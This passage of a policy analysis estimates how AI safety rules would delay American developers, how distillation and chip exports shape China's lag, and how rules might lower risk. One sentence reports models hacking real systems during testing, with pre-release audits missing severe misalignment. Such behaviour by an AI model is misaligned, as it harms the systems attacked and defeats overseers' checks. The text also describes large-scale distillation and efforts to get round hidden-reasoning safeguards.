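Alexander measures a rule's effect as a loss of computing power. A developer that could train a model 10 times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger if rules reduced its computing power by 2 percent. Converting this loss into time requires estimating how many months of progress a given amount of computing power provides.

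Suppose that having 16 times as much is worth 13 months, an estimate that the next section traces to its source. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If a rule takes away a share *s* of a developer's computing power and each doubling is worth *D* months, then

delay = *D* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)).

The logarithm is the number of doublings lost. A loss of 1 percent is 0.0145 of a doubling, which comes to 0.047 months, or about 1.4 days.

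Alexander uses a different rate, in which ten times the computing power is worth one to two years. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months.

| Computing power lost | If 16 times is worth 13 months | If 10 times is worth 1 year | If 10 times is worth 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.4 days | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2 percent | 2.9 days | 3.2 days | 6.4 days |
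| 10 percent | 15 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| 50 percent | 3.25 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

At Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent, the delay from Rule A is between one and seven days, whichever rate is right. The rates differ by a factor of about two, so an error in the percentage could easily change the result more than the choice of rate does.

The conversion assumes that the money would otherwise have bought computing power. A developer with plenty of cash but too few chips could pay its testers and still train the same model without any delay. The conversion also assumes that computing power mainly determines how good a model is. Alexander argues that it does, because better training methods soon spread from one country to the other. But if progress depends on a small number of exceptional researchers, taking them away from research to write safety reports would cause a much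 longer delay than one calculated from their salaries. Finally, the conversion counts only money spent. If a company has to stop work for a week while it waits for a test result, it is delayed by a week even if the test is cheap.

### When the loss recurs

In this calculation, if the developer has 1 percent less computing power for every model it trains, it stays 1.4 days behind where it would have been, and the gap doesn't grow.

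This stops being true if AI research compounds. Once AI systems do much of the research, developers need computing power to run those systems as well as to train new models, so a developer with less of it also finds improvements more slowly and falls a little further behind every day. If a rule slows all research by a share *s*, work that would have taken *T* months takes *T* ÷ (1 − *s*). A slowdown of 1 percent adds 3.7 days to a year's work and 11 days to three years' work. A slowdown of 10 percent adds 41 days to a year's work. The formula holds for both steady growth and an intelligence explosion, provided that the rule slows every part of the process equally. If some inputs, such as new chips, keep arriving on their old schedule, the delay is shorter.

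Each day of delay also sets a developer back further when AI improves faster. A delay of 3.7 days leaves a developer's systems 0.7 percent less capable if capability doubles every year, but 8 percent less capable if it doubles every month. Someone who believes in recursive self-improvement therefore has two reasons to take a small slowdown more seriously than Alexander's arithmetic suggests.

Lost revenue can compound too. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that regulation diverts a company's resources from their most productive use, which over time may cost much more than compliance itself. For instance, an AI company that loses sales this year may buy fewer chips next year.

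### Krishnan's objection

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, thinks Alexander's method badly underestimates how much a rule slows a company down. Comparing the testing budget with the training budget works only if compliance is separate from the company's other work, and Krishnan says no organisation works like that. More coordination slows down everyone trying out new ideas. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He argues that the strain they put on the business is far greater than their share of the staff. He also doubts that more compliance work will attract the brilliant young people AI companies want to hire.

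If Krishnan is right, a rule is more like a slowdown of all research than a one-time loss of computing power. With a doubling time of 3.25 months, losing 10 percent of computing power once delays research by about two weeks. Working 10 percent more slowly delays it by almost six weeks in the first year, and the delay keeps growing after that.

However, Krishnan doesn't measure the strain at Facebook, and its lawyers do much more than handle regulations. He accepts that they also prevent mistakes, which is presumably why the company employs them. Alexander's 1 percent already includes a tenfold allowance for staff, complexity and delay, so the disagreement is about whether ten times is enough. Krishnan also says that the major developers already spend heavily on testing and monitoring their models, and that much safety work is ordinary engineering that any good product needs. The burden of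 a rule is only what it adds to this work. On recruitment, a reader with many friends in AI research replied that nearly all of them wanted companies to build AI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. He admits that his friends may not be typical, but Krishnan offers no evidence to the contrary.

Krishnan also worries that rules accumulate. He calls regulation a ratchet and cites finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. O'Keefe and Frazier give examples of how expensive accumulated rules can become. HSBC once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with financial crime rules, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. Quality requirements for nuclear power plants add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel.

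Alexander himself asks what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and there were ten such burdens. Ten rules that each took a tenth of a developer's remaining computing power would leave it with 35 percent. The delay would be about five months if each doubling of computing power saves 3.25 months, and 11 months if a tenfold increase saves two years. His conclusion therefore depends on there being few rules, as well as on each rule using little computing power.

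### Measured effects in other industries

Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used data on occupations to estimate how much of their wage bill American firms spend on compliance tasks. The average is 1.34 percent, and it has risen over time. The share is highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms. One percent therefore seems a reasonable guess for direct costs, especially since the 1.34 percent covers every kind of regulation. But these figures count only the wages of people doing compliance work, so they leave out the friction that Krishnan describes.

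Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, come closer to measuring it. They studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Larger firms were generally more likely to file patents, but the share that did so dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Since this could have other causes, they also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. A 10 percent increase in the size of a firm's market typically raised its patenting by about 1.1 percent, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. Those firms seem to have avoided innovations that might have pushed them over the threshold.

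Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. This supports Krishnan's claim that a rule can do more damage than its price suggests. The ratio of lost innovation to direct cost may be higher than these figures imply, because the 2.6 percent is inferred from firms' behaviour rather than their accounts and so already includes some of the hassle. If a safety rule slowed frontier research by 5.7 percent, it would delay each year of work by about three weeks.

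The effect on frontier developers will probably be smaller. The French rules discouraged firms from growing, but a company with billions of dollars in revenue won't shrink to escape SB 53's heavier duties, which start at $500 million. It also can't easily escape them by splitting up, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together (DLA Piper, 2025). The French rules also reduced minor innovations but not radical ones, though this is less reassuring for AI, where many small improvements can add up to a large advance. Studies of labour laws also disagree. Aghion and colleagues cite one that found more innovation in American states after they strengthened employment protection.

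The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, had much larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. When the law took effect in May 2018, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. Useful apps were lost too, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

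GDPR applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, wherever they are based, so Janßen and colleagues had few unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the app market at the time could explain part of the fall. Besides creating paperwork, GDPR restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which was how many apps made money. The study is good evidence that a broad law can drive small producers out of a market. It is much weaker evidence of how far a rule would slow down a few very rich companies that intend to stay regardless.

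Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, because companies invest more when they know what the law requires. He claims that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, though subsidies and cheaper batteries surely helped. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. By analogy, AI safety rules might encourage better safety technology, which would be valuable but wouldn't necessarily make AI more capable sooner.

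### Rules that make developers wait

The longest delays come from rules that forbid a project to go ahead until someone has finished a review. In the United States, the federal government must prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which estimated that an average statement took 1,675 days (about 4.6 years) and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. On a $1 billion project, the statement would use at most 0.2 percent of the budget. Anyone who estimated the delay from the price, as Alexander does for AI, would have underestimated it by years.

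Drug companies also have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new medicine before they can sell it. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* examines laws that let the FDA charge companies fees and set time limits for its reviews. Approval times stood at 24.2 months and would have fallen to 20.4 months on the existing trend, but the laws made them fall faster. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) studies a later programme for promising drugs, the Breakthrough Therapy Designation. The programme shortened clinical development by 23 percent without any measurable effect on how safe the drugs turned out to be. Inexperienced companies benefited most, and trials became simpler. A large part of the delay from a safety review can therefore come from how the regulator runs it and have little to do with safety.

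Rule A involves no such wait, since a developer can prepare its safety report while it finishes the model. A heavier rule, such as the requirement for independent testing throughout training that California's November 2026 proposals suggest, could cause a delay if training had to stop while the testers worked.

Rule B does not restrict internal use, so a developer's main loss is revenue. If lost sales forced a developer to cut its computing power by 10 percent, the delay would be two weeks to a month, according to the table above. If investors were willing to lend against future sales, the delay might be close to zero.

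The result is very different if the hold also covers internal use. Suppose the new model would make research *m* times as fast, and the developer can't use it for *H* months. The delay is then *H* × (1 − 1 ÷ *m*). A six-month hold delays research by three months if the model would have doubled the pace, and by four and a half months if it would have quadrupled it.

The same formula applies to the version of Rule C that restricts automated AI research. A two-year ban on systems that would have doubled the pace of research delays it by a year. If the systems would have made research ten times faster, the delay is almost 22 months. The delay to expect ranges from very little, for someone who doubts that AI can do much research, to nearly the full length of the ban, for someone who expects an intelligence explosion. The disagreement about AI's importance therefore affects the estimated delay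 far more for this rule than for Rule A.

A ceiling on computing power causes no delay until a developer reaches it. After that, each month the ceiling stays in place can add up to a month of delay, though better algorithms would allow some progress. The delay therefore depends on how long the ceiling lasts, and it makes little sense to express it as a percentage of training cost.

### Estimates for AI rules

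Published figures on what frontier developers spend to comply with the laws of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and most available figures are forecasts. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the EU's AI law then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of total investment in a model, which is close to Alexander's range. But The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, and calculated it before any company had complied with the law.

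*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow two sets of rules, including California's new privacy provisions. The chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than officials had. Their estimates may have included tasks that officials missed, or they may have been wrong. Only records from companies that have complied could settle the question. AI companies' self-imposed pauses in 2026, which a later section examines, are better evidence about delay, though not about the cost of paperwork.

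One to seven days is a fair estimate of the delay from Rule A, given the available evidence, if compliance stays largely separate from research. If compliance slows the whole company by 5 to 10 percent, the delay is three to six weeks for each year of work. No published evidence shows that disclosure and testing rules have slowed a frontier developer that much, but a cautious estimate should allow for it.

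Complying with a rule may take less time as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, expect AI systems to do much of the compliance work. They could run tests, compile reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators, but they couldn't provide physical security at a data centre. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once automation has brought the cost of compliance below a set level.

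This possibility weakens one version of the argument from importance. A person who expects AI to outperform the best human researchers within a few years should also expect it to write a good safety report quickly. But automation would not shorten a mandatory waiting period, and regulators would need some reason to trust a safety test run by the same kind of system it is meant to check.

### Rules on users and the case of Colorado

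The calculations so far concern rules on the companies that build models, but other rules apply to the hospitals, schools and employers that use them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers. The EU's AI Act also covers organisations that use AI in their work, according to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

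Alexander's example of a rule on users is the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. Any institution that used AI to make decisions about people would have had to assess every year whether the system might discriminate, tell those affected that it was using AI, and let them appeal. Alexander accepts that such a law could damage America's position. The burden would fall on small businesses and non-profit organisations, some of which might never adopt AI. New companies might fail, and one large firm with a good legal team might take over a market because its customers were afraid to try anything else. None of these effects is a loss of computing power, so the conversion used above would not count them.

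The right measure for these rules is how many months they delay AI adoption, and in how many workplaces. The evidence on GDPR is more relevant to these rules than to frontier developers, because GDPR also affects large numbers of small organisations. If Ding is right about adoption, months lost there could matter more to a country than months lost at the frontier.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, and it is due to start on January 1, 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law drops the general duty on developers and users of AI to take care to avoid discrimination. It also drops the requirement for users to set up risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), which criticises the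 change. Organisations will still have to tell people when they use AI in important decisions about jobs, healthcare or housing, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports. The state's attorney general must adopt detailed disclosure rules by the day the law starts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), so the burden on users isn't yet clear.

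Krishnan uses the Colorado law to argue that AI regulation is already slowing the use of AI, but the law's history also counts against his claim that regulation works like a ratchet. Legislators weakened it before anyone had to comply, partly because they worried about its effect on business. California has moved toward heavier rules, going from the disclosure duties of SB 53 to proposals for a cap on recursive self-improvement in little more than a year. Anyone estimating how much time Rule A will take up over several years should give some weight to the possibility that heavier rules will follow it.

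## Estimating whether a rival catches up

If a safety rule delays American AI companies by a month, the United States loses a month of its lead over China only if Chinese companies keep up their old pace. They might not, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Many people nevertheless assume that Chinese companies would keep up their pace. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead".

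Let *d* be the delay to American developers in months, and *c* the share of that delay that Chinese developers also suffer because they have less to learn from. The American lead then shrinks by *d* × (1 − *c*). A six-month delay shortens the lead by six months if *c* is zero, but only by three if *c* is a half. Estimating *c* requires knowing how far behind China is now and how far behind it would be on its own.

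### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the best Chinese model on each day and calculates how long ago an American model first exceeded its capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

More recent figures are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and judged it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A gap that looks small as a percentage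 may still take many months to close. For example, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model outperforms the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent.

Even estimates in months depend on the method. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. They were also 8 points behind on Epoch's index, and since the frontier rises by 14 points a year, that gap is nearly seven months of progress. The two figures differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, a follower may be many points behind a model that is only weeks old.

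Epoch's method is also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The second is more relevant to a race, but nobody can measure it yet. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, the think tank IAPS forecasts that China will match Anthropic's Mythos model in February 2027. Anthropic already had Mythos in April 2026, so the gap would be about ten months. A co-founder of Zhipu expected China to match it before the end of 2026.

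Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to Epoch's average for this reason, giving an estimated lead of about nine months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

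### What China gains by following

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how far behind China would be without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As ChinaTalk explains, IFP starts from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead to about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch observes.

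80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. At the previous section's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, those two doublings come to the same 6.5 months.

Distillation saves so much computing power because imitating a solution takes less of it than discovering one. American developers now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this search by asking the finished American model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026) adds that the American company's computers generate this data, which frees Chinese chips for other uses, and that once one Chinese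 developer's model has improved this way, other developers can distill from it.

Chinese companies do this on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages in five months from five Chinese firms.

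Besides distillation, rivals can draft behind a leader through published research, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk points out that American companies pay high prices for training data and practice tasks that often sell for far less a few months later. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

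MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers a rough check on IFP's figure of 13 months. Its estimates imply that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would be 8 to 12 months behind, or less if it was adding chips quickly. The estimates are very uncertain, and some of the yearly drop may come from distillation.

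The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin. ChinaTalk calls it scarce and names only DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. In one such experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that distillation can work very well, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. The experiment can't show how much a large model would gain from copying a foreign rival that is trying to prevent it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though ChinaTalk says such estimates vary considerably.

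IFP's remaining 6.5 months and Epoch's seven may also match partly by luck. ChinaTalk suspects that the true lead is nine months and that drafting is worth more than 6.5. If both are right, China on its own would be more than 15 months behind, which is more than the difference in chips explains. American companies may have other advantages, or one of the estimates may be too high. The chip count is also uncertain. Alexander put the American advantage at ten times, which would imply a lead of 11 months instead of 13. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of only about six.

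### Limits on computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to two kinds of policy. It concludes that under one of them, Rule C, which limits computing power or automated research, the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it.

The main reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company can give up a large share of its chips and lose only a few months. If a rule made American companies do without half of their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8. That is a loss of one of its four doublings, so the lead that chips alone would give them would shrink by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75.

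The effect on the actual lead depends on how drafting changes as the gap shrinks. If drafting always recovers half of the gap, the lead falls from 6.5 months to 4.9, and *c* is a half. If it is always worth four times as many chips, the lead falls to 3.25 months, and *c* is zero.

| Computing power given up | American advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth four times the chips |
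|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Even so, American companies would have to give up three-quarters of their computing power before China caught up.

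The table doesn't cover limits on automated research, which could shrink the American lead much more. A two-year ban on AI systems that would have doubled the pace of research delays American developers by a year, as calculated in the previous section. If *c* is a half, the lead shrinks by six months, which is most of it. If the systems would have made research ten times faster, the delay is almost 22 months and the lead shrinks by about 11, enough for China to move ahead even if it started nine months behind. *c* would also fall if Chinese companies automated their own research, because they would then depend less on American models. ChinaTalk's reassuring conclusion is therefore least reliable for someone who expects recursive self-improvement and is considering a strict limit that binds only one side.

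### Delays to release

ChinaTalk's other policy, like Rule B, is a longer hold before each release. Suppose drafting gives China about six months of progress. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change.

In a simplified timeline, an American company finishes a model in month 0 and releases it at once. A Chinese company learns from the released model and matches it in month 7, whereas without that help it would have taken until month 13. If the American company instead holds the model back for six months, the Chinese company can't start learning from it until month 6, so it catches up in month 13. The gap between the two public releases is still seven months, but the American company has had the better model internally for 13 months instead of seven.

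| Case | American release | Chinese model matches it | Gap between releases | Gap inside the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Six-month hold, a third of the delay avoided | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Twelve-month hold | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month | 13 months |

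In the third case, the Chinese company avoids a third of the delay without needing a public release, for example by stealing the model or hiring people who know how it works. The public gap shrinks to five months, but the gap between the companies' internal models still grows. The last case shows that holding the model back stops slowing China down once China could have built it alone, and a twelve-month hold nearly eliminates the public gap.

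Which gap matters depends on why someone wants to be first. The gap between public models matters more for selling AI or spreading it through the economy. For anyone who expects recursive self-improvement, the gap between the companies' internal models matters more, because the research happens inside the companies. Delaying releases tends to preserve or widen that internal gap, unless lost sales leave American companies with much less money for chips. ChinaTalk expects them to lose some revenue but doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese rivals.

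### Reasons to think China would catch up anyway

American companies are trying to end distillation, and if they succeed, a slowdown in America will slow China less. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

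If distillation stopped working altogether, the United States' lead over China would grow from about seven months to 13. A six-month hold would then no longer slow Chinese companies, and it would reduce the public gap from 13 months to seven, today's level. A limit on computing power would reduce the lead by more than before, because *c* would be zero, but the lead would be about twice as long to begin with.

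Distillation probably won't stop completely. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and a grey market in China already resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its programming skill harder to copy, but less so than its mathematical skill, because a developer who uses Claude to write software can see each action it takes and test whether the code works. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's earlier report came from MiniMax, which focused on this kind of programming. Programming is also the skill most useful for automating AI research, so distillation may be helping China most in the area that matters most to an intelligence explosion.

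Chinese companies could also rely more on their own ideas. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that a chip shortage has made efficiency more central to research at Chinese companies than at American ones. Moonshot says design changes improved Kimi K3 and denies that distillation was responsible, though the White House says the company used data taken illicitly from American laboratories. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese researchers lead the world in work on efficiency. It also reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

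ChinaTalk doubts that ingenuity can make up for China's shortage of chips, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also spread to America. Alexander says that people who claim scarcity makes Chinese developers stronger quickly drop the argument when he asks whether America should pass much stricter safety rules so that its own companies have fewer chips and become more inventive.

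Talent is harder to judge. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but Qian reports that of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones. But Stanford's AI Index finds that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017. Qian argues more strongly that even a real loss of talent would take too long to matter during a temporary slowdown. Qian also rejects the idea that China's plentiful electricity would let it race ahead, since electricity is of little use without advanced chips and memory.

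A large increase in China's chip supply would therefore weaken ChinaTalk's conclusion most. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and even Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of this year's AI chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether they can sustain long training runs. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, so a rule that shortens the US lead only slightly now could be riskier then.

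### The chance that a delay changes who is first

A shorter lead matters only if it puts the rival ahead at the critical time. Nobody knows how long the lead will be then. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14 months, an average that matches Epoch's figure of seven. A rule that shortens the lead by *x* months puts the rival ahead only if the lead would otherwise have been less than *x* months, and the chance of that is *x* ÷ 14.

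The previous section put the delay from Rule A at one to seven days. Even if Chinese companies don't slow down, that gives them a 0.2 to 1.6 percent chance of catching up. If compliance instead slows American research by 5 to 10 percent for three years, the delay is about two to four months. The chance is then 14 to 29 percent if *c* is zero and half that if *c* is a half. Giving up half of American computing power shortens the American lead by 1.6 to 3.25 months, which makes the chance 12 to 23 percent.

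These figures are probably too high. Epoch's gap has never been shorter than four months, and if shorter leads are ruled out, only the very top of the range for slow compliance, of the losses above, changes who is first. A follower that catches up must also make further progress without a leader to copy. But the record covers only a few years, and a sudden increase in Chinese chips could produce a lead shorter than any so far.

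### Chip exports compared with safety rules

Alexander uses IFP's projections to argue that chip exports affect the lead far more than safety rules do. IFP projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If the United States allowed sales of its advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2, and in a scenario with very large exports, China would add more than the United States.

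At 3.25 months per doubling, adding 31 times as much computing power as the rival gives a lead of 16 months, adding 10 times as much gives 11 months, and adding twice as much gives a little over three. Exports would therefore shorten the lead by 7.5 to 13 months, before any drafting, compared with one to seven days for Rule A. Safety rules would have to take away at least 80 percent of America's new computing power to shorten the lead by as much. One weakness of this comparison is that the projections count only new chips, so the lead would shrink gradually as these came to outnumber the old ones.

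Exports on that scale have not happened. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 11, 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect China's own chip industry. That instruction lends some support to the argument that exporting American chips would keep China from developing its own. Alexander replies that China would use the American chips and develop its own anyway.

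Chinese companies have relied more on renting chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and fly home with it. An interim US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires certain data centres abroad to get permission before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Some data centres that already do so have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. In early December Congress was also considering adding chip restrictions to its annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

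The new rule may already be having an effect. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which may now come in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reports that safeguards against distillation also delayed GLM-5.5, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told reporters that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. The rule's effect will depend on how often officials grant permission.

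People who oppose safety rules because of the race with China should therefore care even more about chips. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that "every month counts" but also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Alexander notes that the chip-tracking technology safety advocates want, mainly for verifying an international pause, would also make it easier to stop chips being smuggled into China. If tracking ended smuggling and raised the American advantage in new computing power from 10 times to 31 times, it would add about five months to the American lead, before accounting for drafting. That is far more than the delay Rule A is likely to cause.

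## Estimating how much risk a rule removes

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no record from which to estimate how much risk a rule removes. Estimates of delay, by contrast, can draw on drug approvals and privacy laws, and estimates of the American lead can draw on several years of model releases. Anyone estimating the risk removed has to work out how a rule could prevent a catastrophe, and then judge how often it would succeed.

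### Four ways to lower the risk

A rule can lead developers to find dangers before release. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company can retrain the model, restrict access to it or keep it private. Rule A (disclosure and testing) encourages such tests but leaves the response to the company's own safety framework. Rule B (a six-month hold before public release) gives outside testers more time. But tests can miss the worst problems. After its models hacked real systems during testing, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

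A rule can also give safety researchers more time. Rule C (a limit on computing power or automated AI research) gives them the most, provided that companies use the time for safety. Rule B lets safety teams study a finished model before its public release, but work on the next model continues.

Rule A is mainly meant to inform governments. That information prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and the officials who receive it may not be able to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, although the federal government would take the lead on a threat to national security. They also warn that requiring companies to report their risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies an incentive to do fewer or less rigorous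 assessments to avoid bad news.

Finally, a rule can protect models from theft. A thief could strip out a stolen model's safeguards, and a rival government could use the model to catch up, so better security helps safety and the race. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their models from insiders as well as outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this requirement the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books. But each company decides how good its security has to be.

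| Way of lowering risk | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangers before release | Encourages tests | Gives testers six more months | Little direct effect |
| Time for safety research | None | Some, on the finished model | The most, if companies use it for safety |
| Informing governments | Its main purpose | Only if testers report to them | Inspectors would see how companies use computing power |
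| Preventing theft | Companies must describe their security | Gives thieves longer to steal an unreleased model | Little direct effect |
| Dangers it leaves | Those that tests miss or companies accept | Accidents and misuse inside the company | Models already built, and developers it doesn't bind |

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

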